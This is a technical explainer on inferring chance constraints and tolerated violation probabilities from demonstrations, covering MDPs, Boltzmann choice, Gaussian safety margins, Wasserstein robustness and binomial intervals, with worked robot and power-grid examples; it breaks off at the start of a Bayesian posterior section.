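# Inferring chance constraints and tolerated violation probabilities from demonstrations

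## Chance constraints, demonstrators and the tolerated violation probability

A chance constraint requires the probability of an unsafe event to stay at or below a stated limit. Unlike an outright ban, it allows some risk. For example, a delivery robot may drive along a kerb where a wheel slip would put it in the road, as long as the slip is improbable enough. Engineers usually write down the constraint and then compute behaviour that respects it. Inferring a chance constraint from demonstrations is the reverse task. An observer uses recordings of a demonstrator to infer which states the demonstrator treats as unsafe and the largest probability of entering them that it accepts. This probability is called the tolerated violation probability, δ (delta). The observer and the demonstrator may each be a person or a program.

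Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented chance constraints as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty. The idea came from work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, as Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. The company had to schedule the making, storage and distribution of heating oil, and demand depended on the weather. Its policy was to supply everyone, but some weather would push demand beyond its resources, as had happened several times. Planning for the worst case meant treating the weather as an opponent with "clairvoyant malevolence". The planners wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", so they limited the probability of failure.

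### The inverse problem

Most work on the subject uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ after action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a single run, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the observer has recorded.

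*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) poses the inverse problem for constraints with no tolerated violation probability. Given an MDP with its reward and a set of demonstrations, the task is to find the constraints that best explain the demonstrations. In the paper's example, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h, but a particular driver on a particular road never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit that the model leaves out. An observer who knows the model and sees the driving has to infer the speed limit.

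A chance constraint adds a second unknown. Given the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and trajectories, the observer must find both an unsafe set U and a limit δ on the probability of entering it, such that a reward-seeking demonstrator who respects them would plausibly produce those trajectories. Scobee and Sastry work with hard constraints, which amounts to fixing δ at zero and searching only for U. Success at finding the boundary, given by U, does not carry over to finding how strictly the demonstrator keeps to it, given by δ, or vice versa.

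Different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. A commuter who never takes the mountain road, for example, may consider ice unsafe or may dislike hills. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give this ambiguity as the reason methods in the field generally assume that the observer knows the reward. This assumption is strong, and it is doubtful for human demonstrators.

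Even with the reward fixed, the inferred constraints need not be unique. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints may explain the same trajectories, so methods look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most probable. Without some preference for small sets, the best-fitting answer is useless because, as Scobee and Sastry point out, it would forbid every state-action pair that the demonstrator did not use. A constraint is binding if it changes the optimal behaviour, and constraints that are not binding cannot be inferred from a perfectly optimal demonstrator. For example, if a forbidden area lies where nobody would want to go anyway, such a demonstrator behaves the same with or without the prohibition.

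### Three forms of chance constraint

"At most 5% risk" is incomplete until somebody says what the 5% refers to. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, attach a limit to each single step and each unsafe state:

$$P(x_{t+1} = x \mid x_t, a_t) \le \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in U.$$

Here x_t is the state at time t, a_t is the action, and ψ(x) is the one-step version of δ for state x. Setting ψ(x) = 0 forbids any action that could lead to x, while ψ(x) = 1 removes the constraint on x. The limit applies to each unsafe state separately, so the total risk allowed per step can exceed the limit for any one state. For example, an action that could lead to any of three unsafe cells, each with ψ = 2%, is allowed a total risk of up to 6%.

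A limit on the whole trajectory bounds the probability of ever entering the unsafe set during T steps:

$$P(x_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta.$$

Celik, Abdulsamad and Peters (2019), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics*, use this form for control problems, written as a minimum probability of staying inside the safe region throughout. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, have a more general version. Each step has a cost c, costs further in the future count for less by a discount factor γ, and the total may exceed a threshold d only with probability δ:

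$$P\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a budget d to at most δ, whereas an expected-cost constraint limits the average total cost. If the cost c is 1 in the unsafe set U and 0 elsewhere, and d is 0, the chance constraint requires the trajectory to avoid U with probability at least 1 − δ.

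The remaining form is joint over several constraints. A drone may have to avoid a building, a no-fly zone and an empty battery. With individual limits, each kind of failure has its own δ_i. A joint limit bounds the probability that anything at all goes wrong:

$$P(\text{constraint } 1 \text{ or } 2 \text{ or} \dots \text{ or } m \text{ fails}) \le \delta.$$

Boole's inequality links the three forms. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If a robot takes 50 steps, each with at most a 0.1% risk of entering the unsafe set, the risk for the trajectory is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%. If the risk at each step is exactly 0.1% and the steps are independent, the risk for the trajectory is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.88%, so the bound is nearly tight. The bound can be very loose when the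 steps are dependent. For example, if the only risk is a fault with probability 0.1% that would put the robot in the unsafe set at all 50 steps, the risk for the trajectory is also 0.1%.

To apply Boole's inequality, planners split a total δ into shares that sum to it and enforce each constraint with its own share. Celik and colleagues split the risk equally over the steps. Vitus and Tomlin (2011), in *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control*, let the shares vary, so that a plan can take most of its allowed risk where that improves performance most. In their small example with two constraints, Boole's inequality was conservative by 0.7% in the violation probability, compared with 72.9% for an older approximation that fits an ellipsoid inside the safe region.

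Dividing a 5% trajectory limit evenly over 50 steps gives 0.1% per step, but an observer cannot assume that a demonstrator spreads risk this way. A demonstrator who takes one step at 3% risk and 49 at zero satisfies the trajectory limit but exceeds the per-step limit by a factor of thirty. A small per-step limit can also allow a high total risk, since 1,000 independent steps at 0.1% each give a 63% chance of at least one violation. An inferred tolerance therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to each step or to the whole trajectory.

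### Why zero tolerance can be impossible

With random dynamics, a limit of zero may rule out every action. McPherson and colleagues use a grid in which an agent can move in any of eight directions but has a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven at random, or about 1.43% for each wrong direction. Beside an unsafe cell, every choice of direction carries at least that much risk, so ψ = 0 would leave the agent with no permitted move. To avoid this, the agent would also have to stay out of the cells next to the unsafe one, then out of their neighbours, and so on until the whole grid was excluded.

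To avoid this, McPherson and colleagues put a floor under the tolerance that their algorithm may infer for a state x′:

$$\Psi(x') = \max_{x} \min_{a} P(x' \mid x, a),$$

where the maximum runs over all states x from which some action can lead to x′. For each such state one finds the action least likely to end in x′, and the floor is the largest of these minimum risks. Below it, at least one state would have no permissible action. The floor comes entirely from the dynamics. If an observer infers a tolerance equal to it, the number describes how slippery the grid is and may have nothing to do with the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

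The difficulty is more general in continuous systems. Engineers commonly model disturbances such as wind with a Gaussian distribution, which gives disturbances of any size some probability, however small. As *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets* (2018) observes, the disturbance then has no finite upper bound. A planner can reduce the risk by widening its safety margin, the distance it keeps from an unsafe boundary, but no finite margin eliminates it. According to *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018), a controller can in general satisfy a constraint with probability 1 only if the disturbances have bounded support, meaning they cannot exceed some fixed size.

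### Random choice and the three-route example

Real demonstrators do not always pick the best action, so the observer needs a model of their inconsistency. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model. For options with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, the probability of choosing option i is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}.$$

The coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses the higher reward. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the formula for an agent whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best reward. Of all choice rules with that property, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least about anything else.

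In the running example, the demonstrator chooses once among three routes to a destination. The reward of a route is minus the number of hours it takes.

- Route A has reward −1 and a 10% risk of a violation.
- Route B has reward −2 and a 2% risk.
- Route C has reward −3 and no risk.

The reward does not penalize the violation itself, so any risk aversion must come from the constraint. With β = 1 and no constraint, the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum, 0.553, gives choice probabilities of 66.5% for A, 24.5% for B and 9.0% for C.

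A chance constraint removes the routes whose risk exceeds δ, and the demonstrator chooses among the rest using the Boltzmann rule. The demonstrator makes only one choice, so the one-step limit and the trajectory limit are the same.

| Tolerated violation probability δ | Allowed routes | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Violation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | A, B, C | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
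| at least 2%, below 10% | B, C | never | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.5% |
| below 2% | C | never | never | 100% | 0% |

When the constraint removes A, the ratio of B to C stays at about 2.7 to 1. In the Boltzmann model, the relative probability of two options depends only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, takes this property as one of the axioms from which he derives the formula, and finds it compelling for independent options but wrong for similar or correlated ones. *LESS is More* (2020) describes the standard failure, the duplicates problem. If the observer lists Route A twice, once for each lane of the road, the model raises the total probability of A from 66.5% to 79.9%, although nothing about the journey has changed. This matters in practice for constraint inference, because the evidence for a constraint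 is often that the demonstrator uses an attractive option less than the model predicts, and that prediction depends on how the observer counted the options.

In a task with many steps, the value of an action must include what comes after it. McPherson and colleagues replace R with

$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(x')], \qquad V(x) = \log \sum_{a \text{ allowed}} e^{Q(x,a)},$$

with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. They compute V from the last step backwards, counting only actions that satisfy the constraint. A prohibition several steps ahead lowers the value of the states that lead to it, so it can change the demonstrator's choices long before the danger is near.

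### Accepted risk, random choice and the observer's confidence

The percentages in the example concern two kinds of randomness. The 2% on Route B is a property of the road, a kind of randomness Pitis calls chance. The 73.1% for Route B in the table describes what he calls choice, the randomness in what the agent selects. The limit δ applies to chance, so a demonstrator can be erratic about which route it takes and still never take one that exceeds its limit.

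McPherson and colleagues test each action against the limit using only the randomness of the environment, as does the three-route example. Lu and Yi instead define the violation probability for the whole policy, including its random choices. At δ = 8%, route A is forbidden under the first definition because its risk is 10%. Under the second, the demonstrator can still take A two times in three, because the unconstrained mixture has an overall violation probability of 7.1%.

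Confidence describes how sure the observer is, and is separate from the tolerated violation probability δ. Lu and Yi's main theorem, which concerns learning safe policies rather than inferring constraints, uses both quantities. With probability at least 1 − ζ (zeta), their algorithm returns a policy whose violation probability is at most δ. If δ = 5% and ζ = 1%, up to one trajectory in twenty may end in a violation even when learning succeeds, and there is at most a 1% chance that unlucky samples lead the algorithm to a policy that exceeds this rate. In constraint inference, the quantity corresponding to confidence is the probability that a candidate constraint is the true one, given the demonstrations. Suppose that three recorded trips all avoid Route A. A demonstrator without any constraint would avoid A on all three trips 3.8% of the time, so the observer has some reason to think that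 A is forbidden. More such trips would strengthen that belief but would not change the violation probability the demonstrator tolerates.

δ also differs from the violation frequency, the rate at which the demonstrator's behaviour actually ends in a violation. A demonstrator with δ = 9% has no route with a risk between 2% and 9%, so it cannot use its full allowance, and it suffers violations on 1.5% of its trips. Even those violations can be missing from the recordings, depending on how they were collected. Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrations never contain a violation, and for random environments they suggest treating the data as a selected sample that leaves out the runs with violations. If the unconstrained demonstrator's record loses a tenth of the trips on A and a fiftieth of those on B for this reason, the route shares barely change, to 64.5%, 25.8% and 9.7%. An observer who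 tried to estimate the accepted risk from the violations in that record would find none and put the risk at zero, although the demonstrator accepts 10%.

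## Theory: when optimal behaviour reveals the tolerated violation probability

Suppose an observer has unlimited recordings of a demonstrator that always picks the best allowed action (the next section covers sampling error). The observer also knows the reward, the unsafe set and the randomness of the environment, so it can compute the exact risk p of the demonstrator's actions. Even then, p need not equal the tolerated violation probability δ, because the demonstrator has no reason to take extra risk that doesn't increase its reward.

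### The binding test

Let r(x) be the reward of a choice x and p(x) its probability of a violation, measured per step or per trajectory, whichever δ refers to. The best reward available at a risk of at most q is

$$R(q) = \max\{\, r(x) : p(x) \le q \,\}.$$

Without a constraint, the demonstrator would make the choice with the highest reward, which has risk p₀. R stops rising once q reaches p₀. If the choices are continuous and R is strictly increasing below p₀, there are three cases.

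- If p < p₀, the constraint binds and δ = p. A larger δ would have let the demonstrator earn more by taking slightly more risk, and a smaller δ would have ruled out what it did.
- If p = p₀, the demonstrator did what it would have done anyway, so the observer learns only that δ is at least p₀.
- If p > p₀, no value of δ explains the behaviour, because the unconstrained optimum was both safer and better. Some other part of the model is wrong, perhaps the reward.

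For example, a robot on a loading dock does best if it aims to stop 9.9 m from the back wall, and it loses reward for every centimetre short of that. The dock ends at 10 m, and the robot's stopping point has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ = 0.2 m around its aim. As with the three routes, the reward does not penalize the violation itself. Aiming at 9.9 m carries a 30.9% risk of rolling off the dock, so p₀ = 30.9%. If the robot aims at 9.67 m instead, its risk is 5% and the observer can conclude that δ = 5%. If it aims at 9.9 m, the observer can conclude only that δ is at least 30.9%.

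For convex problems the test is a case of complementary slackness, a standard condition for an optimum:

$$\mu\,(\delta - p) = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

The multiplier μ is the extra reward per unit of additional tolerated risk. If μ is positive, the demonstrator has used all of its tolerated risk, but if μ is zero, some of it may be unused.

Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, review methods that infer an optimization problem from observed decisions. They call the set of all parameters that would make an observed decision optimal the inverse-feasible set. For δ on the dock, this set is the single value p when the constraint binds and the whole range from p₀ to 1 when it does not. Many algorithms return one number even when the set is a range. The most common rule, according to Chan and colleagues, picks the inverse-feasible value closest to a prior guess. An observer with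 a prior guess of 40% who watched the robot aim at 9.9 m would therefore get 40% back, and the data would contribute only the lower bound p₀.

*Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) illustrates this with a test in which an algorithm had to recover the minimum stock a firm insists on holding and the weight the firm puts on risk. In one case, other parts of the model kept the stock from ever falling below 50 units. The true minimum was lower and so never affected the firm's decisions, and the algorithm returned 50. In another case, the firm was so averse to risk that it bought all its electricity on a fixed contract. Any risk weight above about 5 led to that decision, so the algorithm could not identify the true weight.

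### Discrete choices give an interval

With a short list of options, R is a staircase. If the demonstrator picks an option with risk p, and the least risky of the options with a higher reward has risk q, then

$$p \le \delta < q.$$

In the three-route example, an optimal demonstrator that uses Route B and never Route A has a δ of at least 2% but less than 10%. Observing more trips under the same conditions would not narrow that interval.

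Demonstrations under different conditions would narrow the interval for δ. Suppose the risk on Route A changes with the weather and the demonstrator knows it. If it takes A when the risk is 6%, δ is at least 6%, and if it refuses A at 8%, δ is below 8%. An observer who can set the conditions can halve the interval with each demonstration, so three are enough to reduce its width from 8 percentage points to 1.

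An erratic demonstrator can reveal more about δ than an optimal one. If we add a Route D with reward −4 and a risk of 30%, an optimal demonstrator never takes it, whatever its δ, because D is slower than every other route. A demonstrator that follows the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1 would take D on 3.2% of its trips if it had no constraint. If it never took D in unlimited data, we could therefore conclude that its δ is below 30%.

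The interval can also vanish if δ applies to the whole policy, as in Lu and Yi's definition. A demonstrator with δ = 5% could then take A on 37.5% of its trips and B on the rest, for an overall risk of exactly 5%. Because mixing the three options allows a continuous range of risks, the binding test gives δ exactly. The observer must know which definition the demonstrator uses, since the same mixture would imply a δ of at least 10% under the per-action definition.

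### The Gaussian safety margin

On the dock, the observer needs a formula that connects the demonstrator's position to its δ. Let the aim be x, the edge h, and the stopping point x + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable with cumulative distribution function Φ. The robot rolls off if Z exceeds (h − x)/σ, so

$$p(x) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{h-x}{\sigma}\right).$$

Requiring p(x) ≤ δ and solving for x gives

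$$x \le h - \kappa\sigma, \qquad \kappa = \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

The safety margin is κσ: the noise level times the normal quantile of 1 − δ. Vitus and Tomlin use the same condition in several dimensions, where σ becomes the standard deviation of the noise at right angles to the boundary, and controllers of the kind covered later in the simulated-robot section use it to plan. An observer runs it the other way. If the constraint binds and the demonstrator keeps a margin m, then

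$$\delta = 1 - \Phi(m/\sigma).$$

| δ for Gaussian noise | κ | Margin at σ = 0.2 m | Highest possible risk at that margin, for any noise with this σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.26 m | 37.8% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.33 m | 27.0% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.47 m | 15.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.62 m | 9.5% |

A given measurement error changes the inferred δ by a larger factor when the demonstrator is stricter. Overestimating or underestimating the 0.33 m margin by 5 cm changes the inferred δ from 5% to about 3% or 8%. For the 0.62 m margin, the same error changes it from 0.1% to about 0.04% or 0.23%, so the higher estimate is more than five times the lower.

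The inferred δ also depends on the shape of the noise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the bound used in the last column of the table. For noise with mean zero and a known variance, the probability of landing at or beyond an edge Δ standard deviations away can be as high as 1/(1 + Δ²), but no higher. A robot that aims at 9.67 m could therefore have a δ of 5% and assume Gaussian errors, or have a δ of 27% and guard against every zero-mean distribution with that variance. This ambiguity affects small values of δ most, because they depend on the far tail, where a Gaussian model is hardest to check.

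### An edge at an unknown position

So far the observer has known where the edge is, but in constraint inference it usually does not. A demonstrator that stops short of 10 m may be keeping a margin from an edge at 10 m or a smaller margin from a nearer edge. Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, describe this problem for linear programmes. A decision inside the assumed allowed region looks suboptimal, but it may be optimal for a decision-maker who allowed for uncertainty and so worked with a smaller region. Their methods can infer the amount of uncertainty allowed for. They also note that if the constraint parameters are unrestricted, some values can always make the observed decision exactly optimal, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the inferred parameters are correct.

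In the dock example, the equation for the aim, x = h − κσ, has two unknowns, h and κ. With σ = 0.2 m, an aim of 9.67 m fits an edge at 10 m and a δ of about 5%, since (10 − 9.67)/0.2 = 1.65. It fits an edge at 9.8 m and a δ of about 26% equally well, since (9.8 − 9.67)/0.2 = 0.65. More recordings at the same noise level would only confirm the aim of 9.67 m.

A second noise level breaks the tie. Suppose the floor is wet, σ rises to 0.4 m, and the robot now aims at 9.34 m. Subtracting one equation from the other removes h:

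$$\kappa = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma_2 - \sigma_1} = \frac{9.67 - 9.34}{0.4 - 0.2} = 1.65, \qquad h = x_1 + \kappa\sigma_1 = 10.0 \text{ m}.$$

So δ is about 5% and the edge is at 10 m. If the edge were at 9.8 m and δ were 26%, the robot would have aimed at 9.54 m on the wet floor. On a graph of x against σ, the observations lie on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at h and has slope −κ. An observer can therefore infer the edge's position and the demonstrator's strictness separately, but only if the noise varies.

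The constraint has to bind at both noise levels. If the second observation came from an unusually dry floor with σ = 0.05 m, the margin would be only 8 cm and the limit would lie at 9.92 m, so the robot would aim at its target of 9.9 m. An observer who put 9.9 m into the formula would get a δ of 6.3% and an edge at 9.98 m. The errors are small in this example, but they do not shrink with more data.

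Any two points also lie on a straight line, so they cannot test the model. For example, suppose a robot has no constraint but loses 1 unit of reward per metre short of its target and 1.94 units whenever it rolls off. At σ = 0.2 m its best aim is 9.67 m, the same as for the robot with δ = 5%. At σ = 0.4 m its best aim is 9.54 m, where its risk is 12.5%, because it accepts more risk when safety requires giving up more reward. From these two aims, the observer would mistake it for a robot with an edge at 9.8 m and a δ of 26%. The observer can tell the two apart using a third noise level, though at σ = 0.3 m their aims differ by only about 2 cm. An observer who knows the reward does not face this problem.

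### When the demonstrator misjudges the noise

The demonstrator sets its margin by the noise it believes in, which may differ from the noise the observer measures. Suppose it believes the standard deviation to be cσ, with the same factor c in all conditions. Then it aims at

$$x = h - \kappa\,(c\sigma) = h - (c\kappa)\,\sigma.$$

The observations still lie on a straight line that meets the axis at the true edge, but its slope changes from κ to cκ, and the observer cannot separate c from κ. The slope of 1.65 on the dock fits a demonstrator with δ = 5% that judges the noise correctly. It also fits one with δ = 0.05% that believes the noise is half its real size, and one with δ of about 21% that believes it is twice as large. Observing more noise levels does not help, because the same product cκ appears at each of them.

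The robot rolls off 5% of the time in all three cases, so the observer learns the risk the demonstrator actually runs but not the risk it intends to run. The actual risk may be enough to predict accidents. But to predict what the demonstrator would do after someone corrected its beliefs about the noise, the observer needs the intended risk, and has to learn the demonstrator's beliefs from something other than its positions.

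If the demonstrator instead overestimates the standard deviation by a constant 0.1 m, the slope is still correct, but the inferred edge moves 16 cm closer, to 9.84 m.

### Recovering a power-system operator's caution

The closest published result to a recovery theorem for δ concerns a related quantity. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) considers a decision-maker who has a record of past noise but does not fully trust it. The decision-maker guards against an ambiguity set, which contains all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the record. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Setting ε = 0 means complete trust in the record, and a larger ε means more caution.

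The decision-maker minimizes its cost subject to a chance constraint that has to hold for every distribution in the set. To make this computable, Li and colleagues replace the probability limit with a limit on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst δ share of cases. Keeping the CVaR at or below zero guarantees that the chance constraint holds, but *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) notes that the converse fails in general, so the substitute is stricter. With ε = 0 and δ = 5%, the robot on the dock would keep a margin of 2.06σ instead of 1.64σ and roll off 2% of the time. With a single source of noise the constraint reads

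$$\tau + \frac{1}{\delta}\Big(\lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\Big) \le 0,$$

where N is the number of past samples and τ, λ and the s_i are auxiliary variables that the solver chooses. The radius appears nowhere else in the problem.

The observer must infer the radius ε from the observed decision. Because the forward problem is convex, an optimal decision must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The decision obeys all constraints, every constraint has a nonnegative multiplier, the multiplier is zero wherever a constraint has slack, and no small change to the decision lowers the sum of the objective and the constraints weighted by their multipliers. Li and colleagues fix the decision at its observed value, treat ε, the auxiliary variables and the multipliers as unknowns, and search for the radius that satisfies these conditions and lies closest to a large preset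 number. This in effect finds the largest radius that fits. If the constraint holds with equality, a larger radius would have ruled the decision out, so the largest radius that fits should be the true one.

Their first theorem states that this search has exactly one answer. Their second states that the answer is correct if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The CVaR constraint binds, in the sense that it holds with equality.
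2. The true radius is below a maximum, ε_max, at which the ambiguity set contains every distribution on the range of the noise.

The first condition is again that the constraint must bind. If it is slack, we can infer only an upper limit on the radius, just as we could infer only a lower limit on δ earlier. Once the radius exceeds ε_max, the decision-maker guards only against the most extreme noise possible, so increasing the radius further has no effect.

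The two conditions are necessary but do not appear to be sufficient. The proof relies on the ambiguity set growing until ε reaches ε_max, but recovery also requires the worst-case risk to grow, and the risk can stop growing much earlier. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) shows that a worst-case average over a Wasserstein ball rises in proportion to the radius only up to a saturation threshold, then more slowly towards the largest possible loss. The CVaR reaches that loss at a smaller radius, because only the worst δ share of the probability has to move there.

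In the dock example, suppose that stopping errors average zero and never exceed 0.6 m, and that the worst 5% of recorded errors average 0.41 m. Moving that 5% out to 0.6 m takes a radius of 0.05 × 0.19 m, or about 1 cm, whereas ε_max is 60 cm. Robots with radii of 1 cm and 50 cm therefore both aim at 9.4 m, even though the constraint binds for both and both radii are below ε_max. The theorem must also assume that the worst-case CVaR is still increasing with the radius at its true value.

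### Results on two power grids

Li and colleagues test the method on power station scheduling. The operator chooses the output of each generator to meet demand at the lowest cost. Errors in forecasting demand and renewable supply can overload a transmission line, and the chance constraint limits the probability of an overload to 5%. Li and colleagues generate all the decisions from their own forward model with a radius they set, so the true radius is known.

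The smaller grid has five buses, which are the nodes where generators, lines and consumers connect. With 100 noise samples, ε_max is 0.4036. The preset upper limit is 100, so an answer of 100 means failure.

| What varies | Correct recovery | Failure (answer of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| True radius | 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4036, 0.5 |
| Line capacity, true radius 0.01 | 0.9, 1 and 1.1 times the original | 3 and 5 times |
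| Number of samples, true radius 0.01 | 100, 75, 50, 25 | 15, 10 |

The theorem predicts the failure at a radius of 0.4036 or more. Tripling the line capacity makes an overload nearly impossible, so the constraint no longer binds. Li and colleagues attribute the failures with 15 or fewer samples to how badly those samples represent the noise. This explanation is incomplete, since the theorem has no condition on sample size and both parties use the same samples. The early saturation seen on the dock did not occur here. With a single source of noise, it would begin at or before 5% of ε_max, about 0.02, but the method recovered 0.2. The grid has several lines with separate errors, so the single-source figure does not apply directly.

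The larger test uses a model of the New York system with 11 zones, 13 lines and 335 generators, and noise samples based on real data. Li and colleagues set the radius to 1 for January 2023 and to 0.5 for August 2023, when higher demand made the more cautious radius of 1 infeasible. The method recovered the correct radius in all 48 hourly runs, which took about 400 seconds on average and 2,863 seconds at most. The decisions were simulated, so these runs show that the method works at a realistic scale, but not how cautious the actual New York operator is.

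The method can fail without warning. If the constraint has slack but would start to bind at some radius below the preset number, the method returns that radius, which is too high. With decisions from many hours, Li and colleagues recommend taking the smallest recovered value. That works if the constraint binds in at least one of those hours and the operator's radius stays constant.

The observer in these tests also knows the costs, the network, the noise samples and the violation level, which is fixed at 5%. Li and colleagues recover the size of the ambiguity set but not δ.

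### Recovering the radius and δ together

An observer may not be able to recover both the tolerated violation probability and the Wasserstein radius. They enter the same inequality, as in the formulation in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022), and trade off against each other. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) compares planners that minimize the violation level with planners that maximize the radius, and finds that they choose from the same set of feasible decisions.

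When nothing bounds the noise, *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* gives the worst-case CVaR in closed form: the CVaR of the record plus ε/δ times the decision's exposure to the noise. For the robot on the dock, with a long record of Gaussian errors, the aim becomes

$$x = h - k(\delta)\,\sigma - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

where k(δ) is the average of the worst δ share of a standard Gaussian, about 2.06 for δ = 5%. Even with the edge known to be at 10 m, one aim fits many pairs:

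| δ | Radius ε | Aim at σ = 0.2 m | Aim at σ = 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.1 cm | 9.49 m | 9.02 m |
| 5% | 0.5 cm | 9.49 m | 9.07 m |
| 10% | 1.6 cm | 9.49 m | 9.14 m |

A second noise level again separates δ from ε, provided that the demonstrator keeps the same radius in both conditions. The slope of the line gives k(δ), which determines δ, and the intercept then gives ε. An observer who knows the edge can therefore recover both in principle.

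If the edge is unknown too, the observer can still find δ but cannot separate the edge h from the radius ε using the intercept h − ε/δ. With δ = 5%, an edge at 10 m and a radius of 0.5 cm produce the same aims at every noise level as an edge at 9.9 m and no ambiguity. The observer can separate the edge from the radius only if the robot's exposure to the noise changes while the record stays the same. If driving faster doubles the effect of each error, the robot doubles both parts of its margin and aims at 8.97 m in the first case and 9.07 m in the second. The observer then has to know whether the demonstrator treats fast driving as doubled exposure to familiar noise or as a new noise level with its own record.

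For some rules the separation is impossible. A demonstrator might limit its worst-case average loss over all distributions within a given radius of its model, measured by relative entropy, which is another measure of how far two distributions differ. According to Ganguly and Křetínský, this is identical to limiting the entropic value-at-risk, a tail-risk measure, at level α when the radius is −ln α. A level of 5% and a radius of 3.0 therefore describe the same rule, and no behaviour could show whether the demonstrator tolerates little risk or distrusts its model.

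Li and colleagues suggest adding further unknown parameters to the search and pulling them towards a prior guess, but they do not try this with the violation level. If the decisions all came from a single noise level, every pair in the table above would fit them equally well, so the prior guess would determine which pair the observer reports.

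## Theory: what a finite number of trajectories can say about the violation probability

With unlimited recordings, an observer could determine exactly the probability p that the demonstrator violates the constraint. In practice, the observer must estimate p from N trajectories, K of which end in a violation. This requires no knowledge of the reward or the environment's randomness, only a way to recognise a violation. But estimating p takes a great many trajectories when violations are rare, and p can be far below the tolerated probability δ.

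### Intervals from a count

Suppose that every trajectory ends in a violation with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then K follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the observed count k. At 95% confidence, its limits solve

$$P(K \ge k \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 2.5\%, \qquad P(K \le k \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 2.5\%.$$

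For 5 violations in 100 trajectories, the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the upper limit is nearly seven times the lower. Intervals built this way contain the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever its value.

If none of the N trajectories contains a violation, the lower limit is zero and the observer can assign the whole 5% error probability to the upper limit. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N. For N = 100, the exact limit is 2.95%. Bounding the violation frequency below 5% takes 59 trajectories without violations, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

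A demonstrator can easily fail this test even if its true violation frequency is below the bound. One that violates the constraint in 0.5% of trajectories has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trajectories without a violation. If one violation occurs, the observer needs 473 trajectories to establish the same 1% bound. Measuring a frequency to within about 20% of its value requires roughly 100 violations, which means 10,000 trajectories at a frequency of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

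Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, K/N plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation and works badly for rare events. With no violations its width is zero, even after only ten trajectories. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true value (its coverage). At p = 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one violation, about 15% of all samples, whose upper limit of about 2.958/N falls from just above 0.5% to just below it. Coverage climbs back to 94.8% at 953 trials, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

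### The Beta-binomial posterior

A Bayesian observer starts with a prior distribution over p and updates it with the count. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior is

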